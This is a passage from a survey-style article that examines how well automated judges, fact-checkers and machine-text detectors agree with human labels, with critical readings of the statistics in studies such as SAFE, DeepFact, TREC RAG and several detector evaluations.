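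A comparison in JUDGE-BENCH suggests how much model judges rely on appearances. LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, has a section of ordinary pairs and a section of deliberately misleading ones. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary pairs and 0.58 on the misleading ones, while the kappa of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06. In ordinary pairs the better answer usually also looks better, so a judge that relies on appearances can agree with people most of the time.

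A judge may also match human ratings of one quality while measuring another. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models applied a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and confused fluency with relevance. If fluent summaries in a dataset also tend to be relevant, the judge's relevance scores will correlate with the human ones even though it is responding to fluency. Calderon and colleagues point out that some models may have been trained on the human ratings in SummEval and MT-Bench, which are public, and this could also produce agreement.

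Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for differences that an overall correlation hides. They asked whether judges and people have trouble with the same cases. Eight people and 17 small open models had rated 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For each group separately, the researchers fitted a model in which the odds of giving a score of c + 1 instead of c depend on four things:

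log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − difficulty of the step from c to c + 1

The fitted model predicts each rating, allowing for strict raters and weak summaries. A case counts as hard if its actual ratings are, on average, far from these predictions.

Cong and colleagues found that model judges and human raters partly agreed on quality, with a correlation of 0.372, but hardly agreed on which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.145. When they kept only the three expert raters and the larger judges, the correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but fell to 0.092 for difficulty. The weak agreement on difficulty is probably partly due to noise, since an average of three experts' errors is a rough measure of difficulty, and two rough measures correlate poorly even if the underlying difficulties are the same.

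Noise is a less plausible explanation for the differences between criteria. On consistency (whether a summary keeps to the facts of its source), 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. The judges were least steady on the criterion closest to factual accuracy. Length, word choice and other visible features of the source and summary partly predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for judges, so a developer could use them to pick out some of these cases and send them to a person.

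A judge's agreement with human raters can change when the material changes, because the new material may have a different mix of easy and hard cases. A judge validated on news summaries may later be used on scientific abstracts, or on answers from a newer chatbot whose mistakes are harder to spot. The judge can change too. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they note that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so someone who later calls the same model by name may get different verdicts.

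## Automated fact-checkers tested against human labels

Checking facts is slow and tedious, and people often get it wrong, which complicates testing automated fact-checkers against human labels. In principle, this should be simpler than testing an automated judge of quality, because a question such as what year a museum opened has one correct answer, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is helpful.

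### One passage in six steps

Most fact-checking pipelines follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Lawson runs convenience stores across Japan. It was first established in 1975, and its name comes from an American dairy store."

1. Split the text into claims. This passage has three: what Lawson does, when it began and where its name comes from. The model that does the splitting can miss claims, which then go unchecked, as happened in the study of Google's AI Overviews.
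2. Make each claim stand alone. The second claim becomes "Lawson was first established in 1975", which is still unclear, because the Japanese company dates from 1975 but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found this very sentence labelled true in an existing benchmark and judged it false as worded.
3. Search for evidence. A query about Lawson's founding may return only pages about the American store. Programs that read just the short extracts on a results page often call a claim unsupported when the search fails, even if the claim is true.
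4. Compare the claim with the evidence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, saw GPT-4o overlook the ends of sentences and fail to distinguish police from security specialists.
5. Give a verdict, usually "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". Many tests merge the last two into "unsupported", so a false date gets the same label as a true date that nobody has published online.
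6. Add up the verdicts. If only the date fails, the passage is 67% supported by one method. By a stricter method it is simply unsupported, because one bad claim is enough to fail the whole text.

The strict method magnifies small errors. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whereas its average score by the first method is 95%. A search engine that hides every answer with a failed claim therefore needs a far more accurate checker than a researcher who is only measuring a chatbot's average score.

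Even the datasets that researchers use to test fact-checkers contain many statements that are unclear out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 of these datasets and had a model read each one without its source document. The model classified about 42% of them as too unclear to check, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

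### SAFE's claim to beat human annotators

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, is an early automated fact-checker. It splits a machine-written biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. A year later, Wei, Yang and colleagues published SAFE, which uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It sends several queries about each fact, and a model judges whether the extracts returned support it.

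Researchers tested SAFE, an automated fact-checker, on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled for FActScore, and it agreed with 72% of the labels. They then rechecked 100 of the disagreements, found SAFE right in 76, and concluded that such a program can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

The researchers decided these disputes themselves and could search the whole web, while the original annotators used only Wikipedia. Some of SAFE's advantage must therefore come from better sources. An annotator who marked a true fact as unsupported by Wikipedia may have followed the instructions correctly. The researchers didn't recheck the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. If all of those verdicts were right, SAFE would be right on 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76 = 93% of the facts, but any errors it shared with the annotators would lower that figure.

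SAFE did much worse when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 on sentences from long research reports written by AI agents. It matched 55.9% of the labels. About 60% of the sentences were supported, so always answering "supported" would have done slightly better.

SAFE's main problem was that it accepted only 40.6% of the supported sentences. Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it, which probably explains much of the result. If every sentence contained three facts, a checker that accepted 74% of true facts would accept only 41% of true sentences. Search extracts are also a poor source for checking research findings, because the evidence is often spread across several parts of a paper.

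### Planted errors and natural ones

The choice of test material can matter more than the choice of checker. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven things that a good benchmark should have:

- errors that models made without being told to;
- labels that people have verified;
- long source documents;
- training labels with realistic mistakes, because developers often have to train on such labels;
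- both claims that contradict the source and claims that it doesn't mention;
- text from several models;
- several subject areas.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they examined has all seven, so they built TRIVIA+, which does. It contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents, some of which are more than 90,000 characters long. Like most of these benchmarks, it tests whether answers are faithful to the documents, not whether they are true.

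Chen and colleagues compared several checkers on TRIVIA+ and three older sets. They report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, with "unfaithful" as the positive verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A program can get a fairly high F1 without reading the answers, by flagging them all as unfaithful. Its sensitivity is then 1, and its precision equals the share of answers that are unfaithful. The last column shows this baseline F1, calculated from the shares that the published scores imply.

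| Test set | Model judge | Best checker | Flagging every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.825 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth | 0.617 | 0.671 | 0.31 |
| Dolly | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.51 |

HaluEval, from 2023, consists partly of wrong answers that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The errors in the other three sets occurred naturally. A classifier trained on HaluEval examples is almost perfect on that set, but the same method scores only 0.66 to 0.67 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Answers written to be wrong seem to have features that make them easier to detect.

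On Dolly, which has only 100 answers, the best checker barely beats the baseline of flagging everything. On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers to a question and looks for contradictions between them, also barely beats that baseline, with a score of about 0.34.

Both the model judge and the trained classifier perform worse on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 falls from 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, and the classifier's falls from 0.725 to 0.504. Even after two rounds of training, the human annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The judge matches 74.9% of the final labels, each of which combines up to six votes. It therefore seems to be about as accurate as one trained annotator, although these figures come from different samples.

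A benchmark that takes its labels from a model judge instead of human annotators can make similar judges look more reliable than they are. When Chen and colleagues used the judge's verdicts as the answer key, a version of the same judge with three worked examples in its prompt scored 0.929, compared with 0.692 against the human labels.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, looked for natural errors in conversations that members of the public had with chatbots in 2023. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 800 answers, of which annotators marked 31.4% as hallucinated. They tested how well six openly available models could identify these answers. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 0.639, or 0.643 when also given the earlier part of the conversation. The weakest, Mistral 7B, caught only 28% of the hallucinated answers. Its F1 of 0.385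 is below the 0.48 that flagging every answer would score. A majority vote among several models didn't beat the best single model, probably because the models made many of the same mistakes.

AuthenHallu is difficult partly because it defines hallucination broadly. About a third of its 251 cases are answers that don't fit the request. One user asked how to make amphetamines and got a description of the drug, which a checker that looked only for false statements about the world would pass. In another case, the chatbot worked through nonsensical algebra but arrived at the right price for a bat, 50 cents, so a checker that looked only at the final result would pass it. The annotators agreed only moderately on the first half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.59, and a single person labelled the second half.

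None of the six models could search the web, and the judge in Chen and colleagues' study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The scores in the 0.60s therefore come from older or smaller models without web access. Current models may do better, but the labels limit how well anyone can measure an improvement.

### Whether citations support the answer

The largest direct comparison of human and model judgments of citation support comes from TREC, a yearly series of tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems answered questions using web passages and cited passages for their sentences. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o both looked at nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, and labelled whether the passage fully supported the sentence, partially supported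 it or did not support it.

The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics and could see GPT-4o's label on another 14.

| | Same label | Kappa implied by the label totals |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor worked from scratch | 56% | 0.33 |
| Assessor saw GPT-4o's label | 72% | 0.57 |

It is hard to tell how much of the increase is an improvement. Seeing the label could help an assessor notice something they had missed or lead them to abandon a correct verdict, and the topics also differed. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. On the first 22 topics, it chose "no support" for 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

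Thakur and colleagues had another person label, from scratch, 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. On disputes from the first 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time, and otherwise chose the third label. The paper concludes that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

The assessors made careless mistakes. One found no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. But by the same standard, GPT-4o was wrong on about half of the disputes. If the third person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.51 = 78% and the assessors' was about 70%. This modest lead depends on one person's opinion.

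Many of the disagreements may arise because raters set different thresholds for full, partial and no support. Among the 537 pairs, GPT-4o labelled about half "partially supported", the original assessors labelled 47% "unsupported", and the third person labelled half "fully supported". Llama 3.1 405B, a second model that labelled these pairs, also rated about half "partially supported", and it agreed with GPT-4o far more than the third person did. Using a second model to settle disagreements between a model and people would therefore favour the model being tested, even where both models were wrong.

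These differences mattered less for ranking whole systems. Thakur and colleagues gave 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none for no support, and averaged the points for each of the 45 systems. The rankings from GPT-4o and from the assessors had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, meaning that about nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order in both. The order can stay the same despite many wrong labels if a rater is equally strict or lenient with every system.

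The labels also cover only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence whose evidence is in its second citation can count as unsupported. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the following year's track kept this limit but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

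SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, labels as true the statement that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The label is based on an abstract that reported no convincing link between cancer and common variants of the gene. The same abstract reported about twice the odds of cancer in carriers of a rare mutation, though with wide uncertainty. Geneticists generally regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene, so a checker that draws on the wider research is marked wrong on this item, as Huang and colleagues' program was.

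Seo and colleagues looked for such labels in their 14 datasets. After they had removed the unclear statements, 1,749 remained, and four models checked each one. When a model disagreed with the label, three model judges examined its reasoning. The researchers then read the 344 cases in which the reasoning passed all three judges:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 |
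| The case was ambiguous | 159 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

About 16% of all statements had a wrong or debatable label. In one case, a model accepted a statement about the "Red Devils" because that is a nickname for Manchester United, although the source document never used that name. This case is ambiguous because the document supports the statement only if readers are expected to know the nickname.

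The true share is probably higher than 16%, because nobody inspected the cases where the label and all four models agreed. But the researchers judged each case after reading the model's reasoning, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. The two people assigned to each case initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

Correcting the labels changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had helped find the errors, but related models remained in the ranking and may have benefited if they reason in similar ways.

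The paper also reports that large models do badly on the ambiguous cases. o1 had an F1, averaged over the two labels, of 9.4 out of 100, while random guessing would have scored about 50. This is at least partly because a case could enter the ambiguous set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so a similar model would naturally disagree with most of those labels too.

A second study, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on news summaries from SummEval and a smaller dataset, QAGS-C. The models had to quote any unsupported phrase in a summary and explain the problem. When both models contradicted the benchmark's label, human adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval.

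Two of the paper's authors were the adjudicators, and they read the models' explanations before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case went to a vote in which the two models had two of the five votes. The explanations seem to have affected the adjudicators' decisions. They accepted the models' verdict in 43 of 44 cases when both models had reported an error, but in only 27 of 40 when both had found none. A quoted phrase is easy to compare with the article, so the models may simply have helped the adjudicators find real errors, but people may also find a specific accusation hard to dismiss. The adjudicators didn't defer to every model, though. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the label, they agreed with the model in only 4 of 22 cases.

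Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% after the review. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the adjudicators reviewed only cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. Changing a label therefore either raised both models' scores or raised one and lowered the other equally, so the average of the two couldn't fall.

The two studies also found label errors in opposite directions. Seo and colleagues' totals imply that most of their corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", while Atasoy and colleagues found more hallucinated summaries than the original labels showed. Making every human label slightly stricter or more lenient would therefore correct errors in one benchmark but add errors to the other.

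### Specialists as auditors

Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists check facts on their own. Doctoral researchers wrote questions about their fields, and AI agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research answered them with long reports. Each specialist then checked sentences from three of these reports and labeled each sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The team made the false ones by slightly altering real sentences. In one report, for instance, it changed the share of soil bacteria that carry a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. Other changes swapped two studies' authors or turned one of several causes into the main cause.

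The specialists got only 60.8% of the known answers right. They then reviewed their labels in three rounds. In each round a program checked the same sentences, and where it disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared both sets of reasons and kept the verdict with the better evidence. (The paper speaks of four rounds because it counts the first, unaided attempt.)

| Stage | Program | Known answers right |
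|---|---|---|
| Unaided | none | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers working alone. The test set's mix of supported and false sentences makes this harder to establish than their table suggests. They aimed for one supported sentence to every four false ones, and the final set has 23 supported and 120 false. When scoring programs, they merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". If they scored the experts the same way, a person who answered "unsupported" every time would get 120 of 143 right, or 84%. The experts scored below 84% both on their own and after the first audit.

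Their unaided result still shows a serious weakness. With merged labels, 56 wrong answers mean they accepted 33 to 56 of the 120 false sentences (28% to 47%). If they had to choose the exact label, some of the 56 may be cases where they noticed a problem but answered "inconclusive" when the correct label was "contradicted".

The final 90.9% is harder to interpret because the 13 mistakes could all be false sentences that the specialists accepted or all be true sentences that they rejected. Only 27% of the sentences that the team had not altered were unsupported. With that mix, specialists who made only the first kind of mistake would be correct about 97% of the time, and specialists who made only the second kind about 59%. Publishing the two error rates separately would show which figure is closer to their accuracy on unaltered sentences.

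Another question is whether the programs informed the specialists or merely persuaded them. The paper reports what happened in the first audit when the program and the specialist disagreed:

| At first | Specialist ended up right | Specialist ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, specialist wrong | 32 | 8 |
| Program wrong, specialist right | 19 | 4 |

The specialists adopted the program's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong. If they had deferred to the program, they would have followed it about equally often either way, so Huang and colleagues infer that the specialists weighed the evidence.

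But a much cruder rule would produce the same counts. Suppose the specialists marked a sentence as unsupported whenever either they or the program had done so. This rule would usually be right because most of the known answers were false. It would fail only on true sentences, and the 12 failures in the table could all come from the 23 true ones. The specialists may well have been more careful than this, since they knew the program could be wrong, had to justify their verdicts, and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full pay. But the published counts don't show whether they audited carefully or only became more suspicious.

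The study also had no comparison group that reviewed its own labels without a program, so some of the gain may come from the extra time spent reviewing. The project took over 400 hours for 944 sentences, or roughly 25 minutes each, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check. The procedure cannot fix errors that the program and the specialist share, since it reviews only disagreements. In the first audit, both were wrong about 16 of the known answers, and the review corrected none of these errors.

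The revised labels became a benchmark, DeepFact-Bench. DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% on it with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, while the best competing program scores 69.1%. Unlike SAFE, DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. But both versions also proposed some of the labels during the second and third audits, which gives them an advantage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions could tune the benchmark to the programs that propose the revisions, and they plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

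In a separate test that avoids some of these problems, DeepFact-Eval checked 200 sentences that experts had labelled definitely correct or definitely incorrect in ExpertQA, an older benchmark. Its verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. Fourteen of those 90 sentences were not factual claims, such as advice to narrow down a question. Other experts judged 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing the original label or the program's verdict, and their judgments matched the program's on 28. They could use search engines and language models, though, so their judgments were not fully independent of model output.

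## Detectors of machine-written text tested on texts of known origin

A finished text doesn't show who wrote it, so researchers who test detectors label texts from records rather than readers' judgments. For machine-written texts, they prompt a model and save its output. For human-written texts, they look for proof that the text is older than the models that could have produced it. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected 3,811 Kazakh passages from a May 2022 copy of Wikipedia and from web pages archived before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A page collected today offers no such proof, because so much of the web is now machine-written.

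The positive verdict in these tests is "machine-written", so a false positive is an accusation against a human writer.

### How well people recognise machine-written text

Readers do better than chance but make many mistakes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, gave five admissions officers at an American public policy school 100 essays from real applications. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had labelled half of them as AI-written. The officers rated each essay from 1 to 6 for how likely it was that AI had written it. In a random pair with one essay from each half, the AI-labelled essay had the higher rating about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2, which probably lowered the result. Because the labels came from GPTZero and not from records of how the essays were written, an officer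 who was right where GPTZero was wrong counted as mistaken.

Ozaman cites a Kazakh test in which people answered correctly about 80% of the time on 300 pairs of Wikipedia and GPT-4o texts. Practice probably helps, since Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect machine text accurately.

### Predictability scores, classifiers and thresholds

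Many statistical detectors use *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, and 50 if it gives every word 1/50. Language models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity is evidence of machine writing. It is weak evidence by itself, because people also write predictably, for instance in legal notices or in a language they are still learning.

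A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on which models score the text. Ozaman tested Binoculars, a method that compares the probabilities from two related models, on Kazakh text. Using two of Google's Gemma models, it caught 50.3% of machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of human-written ones, but it did no better than chance using two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A trained classifier learns whatever separates the human and machine texts in its labelled examples. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold mislabels fewer human texts but misses more machine texts. If the scores of human and machine texts overlap, no threshold avoids both errors.

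Ozaman trained such a classifier, based on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, and ran it at two thresholds, the default of 0.5 and one chosen so that it flagged 1% of a separate sample of human-written passages.

| | Default threshold | Threshold set on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Human passages flagged, first 50 words only | 24.4% | 1.0% |
| Machine passages caught, from models used in training | 100.0% | 98.8% |
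| Machine passages caught, from other models | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Machine passages caught, first 50 words only | 99.5% | 67.5% |

The stricter threshold removes nine in ten false positives and still detects nearly as much machine text when the text is long and comes from a familiar model. On 50-word excerpts, it misses a third of machine text. The threshold is also uncertain, because 1% of the 391 passages in the separate sample is only about four passages. Ozaman therefore estimates that the true false-positive rate is between 0.1% and 3.7%.

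### General-purpose models as detectors

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text, which was unreliable in early studies, is now reliable with the strongest models. They gave each model a single document, without web access or examples for comparison, and asked it to estimate the share of the prose AI had written and the share of the ideas AI had supplied. A share of 0.5 or more counted as a verdict of "AI".

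Desai and colleagues sorted 36,427 documents by who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The documents came from 24 public datasets and included peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often three detectors correctly identified who wrote the prose. Gemini 4 Carbon is a general-purpose model from Google, Pangram 4.1 is a commercial detector, and ProseLens was trained by a university group.

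| Ideas from | Prose by | Documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 | ProseLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Model | Person | 50 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Model | Model | 16,149 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Person | Model | 8,539 | 81.3% | not scored | 45.7% |

Carbon and Pangram each found about 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Desai and colleagues measured false positives on 9,687 English texts whose human authorship they trusted. Carbon flagged one of them and Pangram none, a difference too small to show which detector is better. A detector that flagged none of these texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, if 5% of the texts in a collection were machine-written, a detector with Pangram's sensitivity would be right about more than 99% of the texts it flagged.

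The 9,687 texts exclude 2,002 others with human labels. Some of these were web pages with machine-written summaries attached, and Desai and colleagues suspected that machine translation had affected the non-English texts. Excluding them was reasonable, but it removed nearly all the apparent errors. Carbon scored 99.7% on the full set, which implies that it flagged about 35 texts, only one of them in the English set. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, seems to have flagged about 5% of the excluded texts, compared with 0.1% of the English ones. The data don't show whether many of the excluded texts were machine-translated or the models are less accurate outside English.

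Accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents with the four combinations of ideas and prose weighted equally. Across 61 models, accuracy on prose and ideas together had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, misclassified about 18% of the fully human texts as machine-written, even though it was released as recently as July 2026.

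Because most of the 24 datasets are public, models could have seen the documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also ran five models on 1,000 news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, and the models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. Nobody knows whether people or models wrote those articles, so this check would miss any errors the detectors share.

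One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. The main result is unfavorable to the company, because general-purpose models matched its product. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol was also cheaper, at $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376 for Pangram. The company's interest matters more in the news test, which treated Pangram's verdicts as the correct answers.

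### When a person and a model share the work

Detectors do worst on texts that a person drafted and a model then rewrote or polished, partly because it is hard to decide how such texts should be classified. Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits change a median of only 2% of the words. A detector that puts the AI share of such a text below one half is marked wrong, although most readers would agree with it. Some of the 19% of texts that Carbon missed must be cases like this.

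Pangram uses a different standard, calling a text AI-assisted only when the edits exceed a certain amount, which it measures by comparing word sequences before and after editing. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score it on these 8,539 documents. The claim that frontier models match Pangram does not cover this kind of text, which is the hardest to label and probably one of the most common in offices and universities.

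At the stricter threshold, Ozaman's classifier flagged 82.5% of passages that began with about 50 human words and continued with machine text, but only 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished. Ozaman regards the choice of which texts to flag as a matter of policy. This behaviour would roughly suit a publisher that bans machine-written articles but allows grammar correction, but not a university that bans all AI assistance.

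Asking separately about the ideas and the prose gives a fuller answer, but the accuracy depends heavily on the instructions. Desai and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on texts in which a model had put a person's ideas into words. When asked only who had the ideas, it answered correctly for 64% of the texts. When the prompt also gave definitions, required a list of evidence and asked about the prose, it answered correctly for 97%. The reverse case, in which a person retells a model's ideas, was tested on just 50 short stories, and Carbon recognised the ideas as a model's in only 62% of them.

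### False accusations against learners of English

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the best-known evidence against detectors, a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. They unanimously flagged 18 essays, and at least one detector flagged 89.

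The detectors seem to have flagged the essays because their wording was predictable. The essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others, as one would expect from writers with a smaller vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Later evidence is much more favourable. Schnell notes that Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found almost no errors and no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Desai and colleagues' documents include 657 essays by learners of English. If all of these were in the English set, Pangram flagged none of them and Carbon at most one. The essays have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained detectors on them, but a rate near zero is still far below 61.3%.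 It would be wrong to use the 2023 figure to describe the best detectors in 2026.

### Kazakh text and detectors trained on English

Some detectors still have high false-positive rates. Ozaman used 1,530 of the older Kazakh passages and 1,274 machine-written ones to test five free, widely downloaded detectors, all trained on English.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages caught |
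|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones, so a user would do better by reversing its results. HC3 never flagged anything, so it produced no false positives. Desklib flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. If 5% of submitted texts were machine-written, 93% of the texts Fakespot flagged would be human-written. Changing the thresholds doesn't help. When Ozaman set each detector to flag 1% of a separate sample of human passages, none detected more than 1.3% of machine text.

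Ozaman, a native speaker, reread 52 of the human passages and accepted 33. Of the other 19, twelve were broken or cut short, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly Russian. These faults do not explain the false positives, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 accepted passages and Fakespot flagged nine, close to their rates on the whole set.

Ozaman's own classifier, trained on Kazakh text, often missed passages from KazLLM and Sherkala, two models adapted for Kazakh. At the stricter threshold it caught only 47.1% of KazLLM's passages and 62.7% of Sherkala's, compared with at least 96.8% for every international model. Its training data included no text from either Kazakh-adapted model, though a Kazakh newspaper or university might well encounter such text.

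Ozaman did not test any commercial detectors. Turnitin, which many universities use, supports seven languages and returns no report on text in any other, which is safer than guessing. GPTZero and Pangram do not list Kazakh among the languages they support. A vendor that supplies Kazakh universities advertises Kazakh detection with false positives reduced to 1%, but Ozaman did not test that claim.

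### Checking a detector on essays from before ChatGPT

An organisation can measure how often a detector makes false accusations by running it on the organisation's own old files. Isley and colleagues did this with 7,462 applications to a master's programme, each with at least five essays. Applicants in the 2020 and 2021 cycles could not have used ChatGPT. The 2022 deadline was one day after its release, so the researchers assumed that those applicants had not used it either. If a detector flags an essay from these three cycles, the accusation is almost certainly false. The ranges below cover the three years.

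| Verdict counted as AI | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

The rates per applicant are higher than the rates per essay because each applicant submitted several essays. If a detector flags 0.3% of human essays and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of an applicant's five essays about 1.5% of the time. Counting the "mixed" label as a flag raises the rates much more. A university that treated that label as proof would have accused up to one in eight of the 2022 applicants, who could not yet have used the tool. Isley and colleagues therefore counted only the strictest labels in their main analysis.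 They also found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

Old essays cannot show how much machine text a detector misses, and nobody recorded how later applicants wrote theirs. In 2025, GPTZero's strict label flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of applicants, and Pangram's flagged at least one from 45.9%. False accusations at the earlier rates could account for only about one point of this 10.2-point gap. Most of it must come from texts that one detector missed, or from the detectors drawing the line between "AI" and "mixed" in different places.

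Text that the applicant didn't write can also change a detector's label. When Isley and colleagues removed page headers and essay questions from the application files, the label changed for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. More generally, editing a text can move its score across a threshold that worked well on the original.

### Differences that have nothing to do with authorship

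Even when records show who wrote each text, a detector may be responding to something other than authorship. Human and machine texts in a test set often differ in subject, age, length or format, and the detector can learn any of these differences.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measurable features, such as vocabulary size and how often phrases repeat. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97 on the PAN-CLEF benchmark and 0.80 on COLING. Accuracy fell sharply on other kinds of text and on text from other models, and the features that mattered most differed between the two benchmarks. COLING's human texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers, while PAN-CLEF's come largely from fiction, so a classifier trained on PAN-CLEF may have learned to recognize fiction rather than human writing in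 general.

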